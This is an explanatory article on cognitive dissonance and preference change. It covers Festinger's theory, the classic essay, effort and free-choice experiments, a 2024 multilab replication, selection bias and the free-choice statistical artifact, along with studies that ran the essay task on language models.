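# Cognitive dissonance and preference change after choice and constraint

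## What cognitive dissonance is and how preference change is measured

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs, attitudes and actions conflict, according to a theory the American social psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Festinger held that this discomfort pushes people to change one of the conflicting beliefs, attitudes or actions. Since an action is usually hard to undo, people often change what they believe or like instead.

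Psychologists have used cognitive dissonance theory to explain two familiar experiences. A woman hesitates for a week between two flats and signs for one. A month later she cannot see why she hesitated, because the flat she took now seems plainly better. A man badly wants a promotion and does not get it. A few months later he tells friends that the senior job is all meetings and that he would turn it down.

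Both stories also have more ordinary explanations. The woman may have learned good things about the flat by living in it, or she may have liked it slightly more all along. The man may be saving face, or he may be right about the meetings. It is hard to tell these possibilities apart from a real change in what someone wants, and researchers have worked on the problem for seventy years. Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm*, recount how the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen found that one of the standard experiments can appear to show preference change in people whose preferences stay the same.

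### Festinger's theory

Festinger used "cognition" to mean any piece of knowledge, opinion or belief that people hold about the world, themselves or their own behaviour. Many pairs of cognitions are unrelated, such as his example of how long a letter takes by boat from New York to Paris and how a dry July affects Iowa corn. Two related cognitions are dissonant if, taking those two alone, the opposite of one would follow from the other. For example, a person who knows that only friends are nearby but feels afraid holds a dissonant pair. "Follow" here covers what someone expects from custom and experience as well as from logic, so a pair that is dissonant for one person may not be for another.

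Festinger compared the resulting discomfort to hunger, which is unpleasant, comes in degrees and drives people to do something about it. To fix its size, take one cognition, usually about something the person has done. Gather the other cognitions relevant to it, weight each by its importance, and work out what share of the total weight is dissonant:

strength of dissonance = D / (D + C)

D is the combined weight of the dissonant cognitions and C that of the consonant ones, meaning those that fit. The ratio D/(D + C) runs from 0 to 1. Some later summaries word this more loosely. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2020) describes a proportion of dissonant to consonant cognitions, which suggests D/C. Both ratios rank situations in the same order, but D/C has no upper limit.

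We can give invented weights to the cognitions of the woman with the flat. The quiet (5) and the low rent (4) support her choice, while the long commute (4) and the balcony she gave up in the other flat (2) count against it. So D is 6, C is 9, and the ratio is 6/15, or 0.40. She can lower the ratio in several ways.

| What happens | D | C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has just signed | 6 | 9 | 0.40 |
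| She finds work nearby, so the commute disappears | 2 | 9 | 0.18 |
| She decides the commute hardly matters (4 falls to 1) | 3 | 9 | 0.25 |
| She discovers that the neighbours are good company (5) | 6 | 14 | 0.30 |
| She comes to prize the quiet more (5 rises to 8) | 6 | 12 | 0.33 |

Tueanrat and Alamanos (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance Theory*, derive the same four ways of reducing dissonance from the formula and apply them to Festinger's example of a smoker who knows that smoking is harmful. He can quit or stop believing in the harm, tell himself that a car accident is the bigger risk, look for benefits of smoking, or dwell on how large a part of his life it is.

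The table doesn't include switching to the other flat, which would only swap the columns. The quiet and the low rent would then count against her choice, and the ratio would rise to 9/15, or 0.60. Festinger reasoned that anyone who has just picked the option they thought better on balance starts with a ratio below one half, so reversing the decision would raise it. He therefore expected people to think more highly of the option they took and less highly of the one they gave up.

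He also expected more of this after hard choices. If the other flat had had no balcony and her own commute had been trivial (1), her ratio would have been 1/10, leaving little dissonance to relieve. Experimenters therefore usually have people choose between things they like about equally.

In Festinger's account, which cognition changes depends on how strongly each one resists change. The lease and the length of the train ride are facts, but her opinion of balconies and how much she minds the ride can change much more easily.

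Nobody can fill in such a table for a real person. Festinger himself thought it hopeless to list all of someone's cognitions, so in practice researchers use the ratio to judge which of two situations should produce more dissonance. Vaidis and Bran (2019) point out in *Respectable Challenges to Respectable Theory* that researchers have rarely tested even whether more inconsistency produces more discomfort, although the theory depends on it. They add that "dissonance" has been used to mean the theory, the inconsistency that triggers the process, and the feeling that results.

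Their most damaging complaint is that experimenters have often seen an attitude change and concluded that discomfort must have caused it. But a person can relieve discomfort without changing the attitude, for example by denying responsibility or treating the matter as trivial. An attitude can also change for other reasons. Rival accounts such as self-perception, in which people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, do not require discomfort.

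### Four ways to read a preference

A preference is how much a person wants or likes one option relative to another. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they infer it from what people say and do.

Researchers most often measure preferences by asking participants to rate each item on a scale, say from 1 to 10. Ratings give a sense of how far apart items are, but people use scales differently, and the same person may score more generously on one day than on another. Other researchers ask participants to rank items, for instance fifteen household objects from most to least desirable. Ranking rules out ties and hides the distances between items, since first and second place may be far apart while eighth and ninth are almost level. An item also cannot move up without pushing another down.

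Experimenters can also ask for the most someone would pay for an item. They can then draw a price at random and sell the item at that price if it is no higher than the participant's figure. An honest figure serves the participant best, because overstating risks a bad purchase and understating risks missing a good one. However, the figure depends on how much money people have as well as how much they like the item. The remaining measure is later choice, in which the experimenter offers the same pair again or pairs the rejected item with something new. A choice can have real consequences, but it doesn't show how strong the preference is, since someone who takes the hairdryer over the toaster may love it or barely prefer it.

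All four measures are noisy. A person whose liking for a mug stays the same may rate it 5 one day and 7 the next because of mood, inattention or a vague sense of what a 6 means. Chen and Risen model this by assuming that each person has a fixed true ranking of the items, and that random error shifts every stated ranking and every choice slightly away from it. Selinger and Tapp's model has no true ranking. Instead, a person has some probability of giving each possible ordering (fifteen objects allow about 1.3 trillion), and those probabilities are the same before and after the choice. Each stated ranking is a random draw from them. Preferences never change in such a model, yet two rankings from the same person will usually differ.

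A difference between two rankings is weak evidence that a person's preferences changed until we know how much difference steady preferences would produce, and in which direction. The direction matters because the choice a person makes after the first ranking and before the second is also a measure of their preferences.

### The main types of experiment

In a forced-compliance experiment, which many papers call induced compliance, researchers lead people to say or do something that conflicts with their attitude and then measure that attitude. In a famous early study from 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students tell a stranger that a dull task was fun. Many later versions vary perceived choice, or how free participants feel to refuse.

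In a free-choice experiment, participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rate or rank the set again. Jack Brehm, a student of Festinger's, ran the first one. The usual measure of preference change is the spread, which is the rise in the chosen item's rating plus the fall in the rejected item's.

In effort-justification experiments, people work or suffer for something and then say how much they like it. Selinger and Tapp summarise the original experiment, in which Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills put some students through a severe initiation to join a club that turned out to be dull. Those students liked the club more than students who had an easy initiation.

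In experiments on constraint, the researcher removes the choice by assigning an option, forbidding one or putting one out of reach, and then measures whether people's liking increases for the option they have or decreases for the one they cannot have.

Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues list other designs, including one that makes people notice their own hypocrisy and one that confronts them with evidence against their beliefs. Each design has its usual outcome measure, so results from different designs are hard to compare.

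### Effect size and statistical significance

Most of these studies compare two groups. How big the difference is and whether chance could easily have produced it are separate questions.

Researchers often report the size of an effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals scatter around their group's average. Suppose one group rates a task 6 on average, another rates it 5, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2. Then d is 0.5. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one about 64 times in 100. With a d of 0.2, this happens about 56 times in 100, and with no difference between the groups, 50 times.

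To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, researchers report a p value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. They conventionally call a result significant when p falls below 0.05. People often misread the p value as the probability that the effect is not real. The p value also depends heavily on sample size. With 20 people in each group, chance alone will often produce a d of 0.3 in either direction, whereas with 1,000 in each it will seldom produce more than 0.1. A small study can therefore reach significance only by finding a large effect, so if journals publish mainly significant results, published effects will be larger on average than the true ones.

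In their chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues describe a forced-compliance replication, published in 2024, with almost 5,000 participants in 19 countries. They report that students who wrote an essay against their own opinion felt more discomfort (d above 0.22) and more conflict (d above 0.58) than students who wrote on a neutral topic, with p below 0.001 for both. There was only a tiny difference in attitude between students told they were free to refuse and students simply told to write (d below 0.05, p above 0.15), and it could easily be due to chance.

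A low p value is evidence only against chance. If the study's design biases the results in one direction, a larger sample will make the mistaken conclusion look more secure.

### Sour grapes

Philosophers came to this subject through the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster took the fox as his model in a chapter for Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), a version of which became the title chapter of his *Sour Grapes* (1983). Elster used "sour grapes", or adaptive preference formation, to mean losing the desire for an option because it is out of reach, through a process the person neither intends nor controls. He gave Festinger's reduction of dissonance as an example of the mechanism behind it.

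The man who missed his promotion shows where the boundaries lie. If he decides that his superiors fear his ability, he has misread the facts, which Elster classed with wishful thinking. If he decides that the top job is not worth having, that is sour grapes. He might instead notice his own frustration and deliberately set out to enjoy the leisure that a lesser job allows. Elster called this character planning and associated it with the Stoics and Buddhists. Or he might do the senior job for a year and find that he dislikes it, in which case he has learned something. Elster's rough test for learning is that it lasts: put the person back where he started and the new preference stays, whereas an adapted one tends to revert. (The fox himself is an awkward case, as Richard Holton remarks in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, because he makes a mistake about the grapes. A purer example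 would be a fox who just stopped wanting them.)

This matters because many utilitarians judge an arrangement by how far people get what they want. By that standard the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him, since he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them because he could not have them, and Elster thought it hard to defend the arrangement by pointing to a preference it had produced. Holton draws out two objections. The first is that if wants can adapt to anything, every policy satisfies them and the theory gives no guidance. The second is that it seems plain the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

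A utilitarian can reply that people who stop wanting what they cannot have are spared the pain of frustration. Elster agreed that adaptation has this benefit. He also accepted that a utilitarian who measures the intensity of satisfaction, rather than only ranking options, can compare country life with a countryman's tastes to city life with a city dweller's, though he thought this version of utilitarianism had worse problems elsewhere. But he denied that the preference settles the matter by itself. In most cases, he held, one can tell sour grapes from deliberate self-discipline only by looking at how the preference arose.

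## Experiments in which people are induced to act against their attitudes

Elster thought that judging a preference requires knowing how it arose. This is hard to find out about a man who lost a promotion months ago, but easier in a laboratory, where psychologists decide what happens to each participant and can compare people they have treated differently. In the best-known such experiment, from 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith paid students to lie.

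### A dull hour and a paid lie

Festinger and Carlsmith recruited 71 male students from an introductory psychology course at Stanford. Each student came alone and spent half an hour using one hand to fill a tray with twelve spools, empty it and fill it again. He then spent another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The researchers wanted the hour to be so tedious that nearly everyone would dislike it.

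At the end the experimenter falsely said he was comparing students who came in knowing nothing with students who had first heard from a paid helper, posing as an earlier participant, that the tasks were fun. Students in the control group then went straight to a final interview. Acting embarrassed, the experimenter told the others that his helper had not turned up and the next participant was already waiting. He asked them to take over and to be on call in case it happened again. He offered some students $1 and others $20, which would be worth more than ten times as much today.

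Students who agreed went to the waiting room and praised the tasks to a young woman who secretly worked for the researchers. She objected that a friend had found the experiment boring and had told her to get out of it, and most students assured her that she would enjoy it. An interviewer who did not know the student's group then asked what he had really thought, in what looked like a routine survey of the department's experiments. Festinger and Carlsmith reported average answers for 20 students in each group.

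| Question | Control (no lie) | Paid $1 | Paid $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable were the tasks? (−5 to +5) | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Would you take part in something similar? (−5 to +5) | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |
| How important was it scientifically? (0 to 10) | 5.60 | 6.45 | 5.18 |
| How much did you learn? (0 to 10) | 3.08 | 2.80 | 3.15 |

Students who lied for $1 rated the tasks as mildly enjoyable, while students who lied for $20 rated them about the same as the control group did. The two paid groups differed significantly only on the enjoyment question.

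Festinger's ratio explains why the smaller payment should change attitudes more, although many psychologists at the time would have expected the reverse because they thought rewards strengthen whatever people are rewarded for. Every paid student knew that the tasks were dull and that he had said otherwise, and these cognitions are dissonant. The money is a reason for having lied, so it counts as a consonant cognition. If the dissonant cognitions have a combined weight of 6, and the payment has a weight of 2 for $1 and 14 for $20, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75, for the poorly paid student and 6/20, or 0.30, for the well-paid one. The poorly paid student therefore has more discomfort to relieve. He cannot take back what he said, but he can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the tasks were not so dull.

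One rival explanation was that students who worked hard at praising the tasks may have persuaded themselves by coming up with good reasons for liking them. Festinger and Carlsmith had recorded the waiting-room conversations, and raters judged the $1 students no more persuasive than the $20 students.

The researchers left 11 students out of the results. Five suspected the real purpose of the payment. Three refused the money and the job. Two told the young woman that the experiment was boring and that they were supposed to say it was fun, and one asked for her phone number so that he could explain everything later. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group and four from the $20 group.

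The students who refused or confessed may well have been those who most disliked the tasks or the lie, in which case omitting them made the $1 average too high. The omission is unlikely to account for the whole gap, since the $1 average would match the $20 average only if the seven omitted students had averaged about −4 on a scale whose lowest point is −5. But a much smaller correction could have made the difference statistically insignificant, because it had only just passed the 0.05 threshold.

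### From payment to choice

The $20 payment was strangely large for a few minutes' work, and a student might have wondered whether the psychologists were testing his honesty. The American psychologist Milton Rosenberg made an argument of this kind in 1965. He had one experimenter pay students for an essay and another, apparently unconnected, measure their attitudes, and he found that higher pay produced more agreement with the essay.

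Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones proposed in 1967 that both results were right and that perceived choice determined which one occurred. They asked students to write essays supporting a law that banned certain speakers from state campuses, which the students opposed, and paid them either 50 cents or $2.50. They told some students that the decision to write was entirely their own and simply assigned the task to the others. Among students who were free to decide, those paid 50 cents ended up more favourable to the law than those paid $2.50, while among students with no choice the result was reversed. They used a second experiment to argue that Rosenberg's students had in effect committed themselves before learning what the essay involved, and so had never freely decided to write it for that payment.

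Researchers could then leave money out. They asked everyone for the same essay, but stressed to one group that they were free to refuse and simply told the other to write it. People who were told to write it can explain the essay by pointing to the instruction, just as those paid $20 could point to the money. Those who agreed freely have no such excuse and should feel more dissonance.

In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper published a careful version, in which 30 students who opposed a campus alcohol ban wrote about it. Ten argued for the ban after a reminder that they could decline, ten argued for it on instruction, and ten freely argued against it, as they already believed. Since Croyle and Cooper had measured the students' attitudes one to three weeks earlier, they could observe change directly and did not have to infer it from differences between groups. Students who freely argued for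 the ban changed more than the others, with a d of 2.40. That is an enormous effect, and an estimate based on ten people per group is very imprecise. (Croyle and Cooper's second experiment looked for bodily arousal, which belongs with the models and measurements discussed later.)

Aronson and Mills applied the same reasoning to effort in an experiment published in 1959. They randomly assigned college women to a severe initiation, which involved reading obscene words and sexual passages aloud to a man, a mild version, or none. All the women then heard the same recording of a very boring discussion by the group they were joining. Those given the severe initiation liked the group best, presumably because a worthless group would have made their embarrassment pointless. Critics suggested that the reading might have aroused or relieved the women and so affected their ratings. In 1966 Harold Gerard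 and Grover Mathewson replaced the reading with electric shocks and again found that people who suffered more to join a dull group liked it more. Like most dissonance research of the period, both experiments used small samples.

### The 2024 replication

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the essay experiment on a far larger scale in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, partly because earlier samples had been small. This replication, which Buttlar and colleagues summarise, involved 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, working in 14 languages. A journal approved the design and the main analyses before anyone collected data. The researchers excluded disrupted sessions, one whole laboratory where too many students refused to write, and students who had guessed the purpose or did not expect to be at the same university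 the following year. That left 3,822 students, more than the 1,760 needed for a 95 per cent chance of detecting even small effects.

In most laboratories, students gave their opinion of a rise in tuition fees in a survey, on average about two weeks before the session. The Bergen laboratory used harder exams as its topic, and one in Tehran used 6 a.m. classes. At the session, students did an unrelated task and then learned from the computer that a university committee was considering a large fee increase, had enough arguments against it, and now needed arguments in favour.

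Each student then called the experimenter over. The experimenter simply told students in the low-choice group to begin. Students in the high-choice group were told that taking part was completely up to them, then agreed aloud and signed a form. A third group was also told that taking part was up to them, but they were asked to suggest other topics for future committees, which did not require them to argue against their own views. The experimenters knew who had a choice but not which of those students would write in favour of higher fees. Everyone had up to five minutes to write and then rated the policy from 1 to 9.

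| Average answer | High choice, essay for the policy | Low choice, essay for the policy | High choice, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy beforehand (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change, among those measured twice | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
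| Conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The top row reports the manipulation check. Students the experimenter had reminded of their freedom felt much freer to decline than students told to begin (d = 0.77), so the manipulation worked.

Perceived choice made no detectable difference to participants' attitudes. The high-choice and low-choice groups wrote the same kind of essay and differed only in perceived choice, so comparing them isolates its effect. After the essay, the difference was d = −0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), slightly opposite to the predicted direction. Measured as change from the earlier survey, it was d = 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.11). Two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had estimated the effect in experiments of this type at 0.81 and 0.51. Results varied between laboratories no more than chance would allow,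 so choice does not seem to have had a large effect in just a few of them.

Arguing against their own view affected students' attitudes. Those who wrote the high-choice essay in favour of higher fees supported them more than those who wrote a neutral essay on another topic (d = 0.26 afterwards and d = 0.31 for change since the first survey). The neutral writers' support had also risen by 0.47 points since the first survey, so only about half of the one-point rise among the high-choice writers can come from the essay. On average, the high-choice writers still strongly opposed the increase.

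The comparison does not separate the different effects that writing an essay against one's own opinion may have. The students contradicted themselves, as Festinger's account requires, but they also spent several minutes thinking of reasons for a policy they had probably never tried to defend, and some of those reasons may have been good. Or they may have inferred a milder opinion from their own essays, as self-perception theory proposes.

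Vaidis and colleagues favour dissonance over self-perception because the essay writers reported more discomfort and conflict, which self-perception does not require. But these feelings did not account for the attitude change. Among high-choice essay writers, those who reported the most discomfort supported the fee increase least, perhaps because the students who opposed it most found it hardest to defend. The students also answered the questions about feelings after the attitude question, and by then some might already have resolved their discomfort by changing their minds. The study was not designed to test the role of feelings, and Vaidis and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about it.

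### The dispute over the result

The journal published three commentaries, and *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) answered them on behalf of the replication's lead researchers. Eddie Harmon-Jones, a leading dissonance researcher, and Cindy Harmon-Jones thought the low-choice group had felt too free. The group's average rating of how free they felt was 4.44 on a nine-point scale, which is close to the middle, so these students may also have felt responsible for their essays, and both groups may have changed their attitudes for the same reason. The average ratings were lower in a selection of earlier studies.

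Sleegers and colleagues checked 61 earlier studies and agreed that their low-choice group had felt freer than most. But they found nine studies in which low-choice participants had felt freer still, and the researchers in all nine had interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory. Dissonance researchers also disagree about how much freedom is too much for a low-choice group. Some think that attitude change increases steadily with perceived choice, in which case a two-point gap in perceived choice should have produced at least a small gap in attitudes. Others think that choice works like a switch, in which case both groups could have been above the threshold, which nobody had specified in advance.

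The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that the opening task, the length of the essays, or masks and other pandemic precautions could have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that pandemic stress should also have eliminated the difference between the essay writers and the neutral writers, but it had not. People are nearly always doing something before they make a decision, so if a few minutes of an unrelated task can remove the effect of choice, that effect can hardly matter much outside the laboratory. In their commentary, Wilson Cyrus-Lai, Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann pointed out that researchers often blame local conditions or inexperienced laboratories when large replications fail, though the evidence seldom supports either explanation.

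In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, rather than by which instruction the student had received. Students who wrote in favour of the policy moved towards it only if they reported high freedom, as dissonance theory predicts. But students were not assigned to feel free. Someone strongly opposed to higher fees may both resent the task and refuse to change their mind, while an easygoing person may feel free and change their mind easily. And because the question about freedom came after the attitude question, students who had come to like the policy more may have remembered the essay as more voluntary. Sleegers and colleagues add that among the neutral writers, greater perceived freedom went along with less change, and dissonance theory has no obvious explanation for that.

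Sleegers and colleagues tested only one type of experiment, so they do not claim to have refuted the theory. Their stronger point is that earlier studies were too small. They tabulated 104 essay studies that manipulated choice and found an average of about 17 people per condition. None had the 86 per condition needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.43, a typical published effect in social psychology. With 17 people in each of two groups, an effect of that size would reach significance only about one time in five, and no observed difference smaller than about 0.7 could reach it. If most of these studies nonetheless reported success, many failures probably went unpublished.

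Choice had no average effect in these data, but it might have one among certain people. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* is a registered plan to test this in the same data, across 18 countries. Self-construal is how people define themselves, as independent individuals or through their relations with others. The hypotheses are that effects will be stronger among people who see themselves as more independent, in more individualistic countries, and in countries whose people describe themselves as more independent on average. The reasoning is that freely contradicting one's own attitudes is more threatening to someone who sees their actions as expressions of a private self. The researchers wrote the plan before running the analyses, so it contains no results. Earlier support for the idea came mostly from the free-choice experiment, whose main measure can show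 a change where there is none. Because the average effect was zero, a clear effect among independent people would have to go with a zero or reversed effect among the rest.

### Why refusals matter

Selinger and Tapp's account of the free-choice experiment shows how a choice can be evidence of what a person already liked. The essay experiment avoids this problem as long as everyone does as they are asked. The researcher assigns the conditions at random, and if every student writes in favour of higher fees, a particular student's essay is not evidence of that student's opinion.

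When students can refuse to write the essay, their choice to write it reveals their attitude. Suppose that each group has 100 students, of whom 75 rate a policy 3 and 25 rate it 1, and that nobody changes their mind. All 100 low-choice students write the essay, and their average rating is 2.5. In the high-choice group, 20 of the students who rated the policy 1 decline, and the researcher drops them. The remaining 80 average about 2.9. The difference between the groups is a d of roughly 0.5 in the predicted direction, about as large as one of the published meta-analytic estimates, even though nobody's attitude changed.

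Researchers have traditionally excluded people who declined the task or included arguments for their own side, and Vaidis and colleagues note that this can remove around 20 per cent of a condition. Random assignment cannot correct the resulting bias, because these exclusions happen after assignment. The bias also tends to be worse in the group where researchers expect more change, since emphasising that people may refuse makes refusal more likely.

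The researchers' main analysis included people who had not complied. They then repeated the analysis in the traditional way, dropping 11 per cent of the high-choice essay writers and 6 per cent of the low-choice ones. The difference between the groups changed from −0.03 to +0.015. Both figures are close to zero, but the change was in the direction that dissonance theory predicts, and larger and more uneven omissions can produce larger shifts. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping everyone in the comparison, although this means including some people who never wrote the essay. Otherwise, they can try to get nearly everyone to comply and report how many in each group did not.

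### The essay experiment on a language model

Psychologists have begun to run experiments designed for people on large language models, which are programs trained on text to predict what comes next. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave the essay task to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution as a control. They then told it that an unrelated task was starting and asked it to rate Putin on four questions, giving its true perceptions based on its broad knowledge.

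In the first study, which had 50 conversations per group, the ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay, with a d of 2.16 after a favourable essay and 1.80 after a hostile one, both measured against the control. The second study had 900 conversations and varied the instructions. In half of them, GPT-4o was told that it could freely choose which essay to write, though one kind would be more useful, and in the other half it was told to write one kind. The gap between ratings after favourable and hostile essays was about a third wider when GPT-4o was told it could choose. Lehr and colleagues also had another model grade the essays and found that differences in quality did not explain the result.

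They conclude that GPT-4o shows a functional analogue of a human sense of self, though they add that this implies neither consciousness nor free will. A language model produces each new word from the text already in its context window, so a glowing essay about Putin will tend to make the text that follows more positive. They argue that this effect should be the same whether the prompt offers a choice or gives an order, so the extra change under choice needs another explanation.

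Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reject that inference. They argue that everything a language model does depends on its context window, including its response to the word "choose", and that small changes in a prompt's wording or layout are known to alter outputs in ways that have nothing to do with a self. They also repeated the first study in three forms, with the user sometimes supplying the essay. The ratings followed the essay's slant regardless of who wrote it. Dissonance theory would not predict this, since people should not feel uneasy about an essay someone else wrote.

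This explains the basic shift well, but Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between choice and command, which is the result that Lehr and colleagues rely on most. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had described mimicry all along, and they offer new data against the critics' evidence. A useful test would compare the choice wording with several other rewordings of the command that have nothing to do with freedom. If those moved the ratings just as much, the effect would not be specific to choice.

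Research on other tasks also suggests that earlier text has a broad influence on these models. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that opinion statements placed in the context changed the views a model expressed. Statements opposed to the model's usual answer had the largest effect, but even repeating its own earlier answer had some effect. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models stuck with an earlier answer when they could see it, even after receiving advice against it. The researchers tested whether the models were merely copying the visible answer and concluded that copying did not fully explain the effect. Consistency with earlier text may therefore take more than one form, and none of these findings requires discomfort to explain it.

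The very large effect sizes for GPT-4o are not comparable with human ones either. Their standard deviation reflects only how much one model's answers vary when researchers repeat the same questions. That variation is probably much smaller than the variation between people, and a smaller standard deviation makes d larger.

It is unclear what GPT-4o's answers reveal about people, because the model learned both from text in which people justify their decisions and from textbooks, articles and lecture notes that explain cognitive dissonance and describe perceived choice as its key ingredient. A pattern in its answers may therefore come from how people behave or from how psychologists have described them. The model's ratings shifted more under apparent choice, as the textbooks of the past fifty years would lead one to expect, but the students in 38 laboratories showed no such difference. A researcher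 who had used GPT-4o in place of students would have predicted the wrong result.

Models can still be useful for examining a theory, as opposed to testing it on people. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) built simulated participants from Google's Gemma 2 model and put them through the boring task and two other classic experiments. In one version, the participants had no added reasoning steps, and their attitudes never changed. In the other three, they followed a sequence of questions based on Festinger's theory, on self-perception, or on Aronson's idea that people protect their view of themselves as good and competent. All three reproduced the classic results, so success in the simulation cannot show which theory is right. The simulations also needed a good deal of adjustment by hand. In an early version, every simulated participant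 waited in a café before the experiment, and some were already in dissonance when it began because a café did not suit their personalities. The researchers had to let each one wait somewhere that suited the character, a detail not specified in the original theories.

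## The free-choice experiment and its statistical artifact

Selection can bias the result of the essay experiment only when some people refuse to write. In a free-choice experiment, every participant makes a real choice between two items, and the researcher then sorts the data by that choice. Psychologists used this method for more than fifty years before Chen and Risen explained how it could mislead them.

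### Brehm's household articles

Brehm, in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), described the first free-choice experiment, which involved 225 women from introductory psychology classes at the University of Minnesota. He told them that he was doing consumer research for several manufacturers and that each of them would receive a product as payment. Each student inspected eight articles that sold for about $15 to $30, including a toaster, a coffee-maker, a desk lamp and a portable radio. She then rated how desirable she found each one on a scale from 1 to 8.

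Brehm next offered each student two of the products and told her that she could keep the one she chose. He claimed that the pair came at random from a list, but he had picked it using her ratings. One product was always one she had rated fairly highly, at about 5, 6 or 7. He paired it with one she had rated about one point lower to make the choice hard, or two or three points lower to make it easy. He boxed the product she chose, tied the box with string and put it with her belongings to convince her that she was getting it. She then read short reports on four of the eight products, each giving good and bad points, and rated all eight again with the products out of sight. Brehm explained the experiment only afterwards, and the students did not get the products.

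Later experiments kept these stages, though many asked people to rank the items instead. Written as a formula, the spread is:

spread = (rise in the chosen item's rating) + (fall in the rejected item's rating)

Suppose a student rates the toaster 6 and the lamp 5, chooses the toaster, and later rates them 6.5 and 4.5. The toaster has risen by 0.5 and the lamp has fallen by 0.5, so the toaster's lead has grown by 1, which is the spread. If she had chosen the lamp and given the same ratings, the spread would be −1, because the chosen item would have fallen by 1 relative to the rejected one.

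Brehm reported these averages:

| Choice | Reports covered | First ratings (chosen, rejected) | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Other articles | 6.19, 5.23 | +0.26 | −0.66 | 0.92 |
| Easy | Other articles | 5.98, 3.54 | +0.38 | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| Hard | The two on offer | 6.05, 5.07 | +0.38 | −0.41 | 0.79 |
| Easy | The two on offer | 6.00, 3.47 | +0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

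Brehm corrected the changes in ratings for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme the second time. A student who gives an article a very high rating has probably rated it a little too high, so her next rating will tend to be lower even if she likes the article just as much. Brehm estimated this drift from the articles that were not part of the choice and subtracted it.

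Hard choices produced more spread than easy ones, as Festinger's theory predicts, but the difference was statistically significant only among students who read about the two articles they were choosing between. Brehm also led 30 students to believe they were getting an article they had not chosen. After the correction, their ratings of the gift showed no change, so he concluded that owning something did not by itself make people like it more.

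Brehm considered another explanation, that people dislike being torn between two options and end the conflict by favouring one. By accident, 30 students had chosen between similar articles, such as a toaster and a grill. Among students who faced a hard choice, those choosing between similar articles were more likely than the others to report some conflict (88 per cent against 63 per cent), but less likely to change their ratings in the expected direction (27 per cent against 59 per cent). Brehm reasoned that similar articles have many features in common, so choosing one means giving up little and causes little dissonance. Only 11 of the 30 students faced a hard choice, however, and the difference in ratings could easily be due to chance.

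Dozens of free-choice experiments followed. According to Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Kenworthy and colleagues pooled 18 studies in a 2011 meta-analysis and estimated the effect at d = 0.61 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 0.66), a little more than a medium effect by the usual conventions.

Brehm left 48 students out of his main results because they chose the article they had rated lower. He found that, if anything, their ratings had also moved in favour of what they chose, which seemed to support his conclusion. But ratings would be expected to move this way even if people's preferences never changed.

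### Three fruits

The problem is easiest to see with three items. Suppose a girl gives an apple, a banana and a cherry the same rating, 7 out of 10. We offer her the apple or the banana and she takes the apple. We then offer her the banana or the cherry. If she likes all three exactly equally, she should take the banana half the time. But a 7 covers a range of liking, and she probably likes one fruit slightly more than another. There are six possible orders:

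| Her true order, best first | Would she take the apple over the banana? | Would she take the banana or the cherry? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, banana, cherry | Yes | Banana |
| Apple, cherry, banana | Yes | Cherry |
| Cherry, apple, banana | Yes | Cherry |
| Banana, apple, cherry | No | Banana |
| Banana, cherry, apple | No | Banana |
| Cherry, banana, apple | No | Cherry |

Before she chooses, the banana beats the cherry in three of the six orders. Once she has taken the apple over the banana, only the three orders that rank the apple above the banana fit, and the banana beats the cherry in just one of them. If the orders are equally likely and she always takes the fruit she likes more, she will pick the banana over the cherry a third of the time. Her first choice is evidence that she probably never liked bananas much, and her preferences have not changed.

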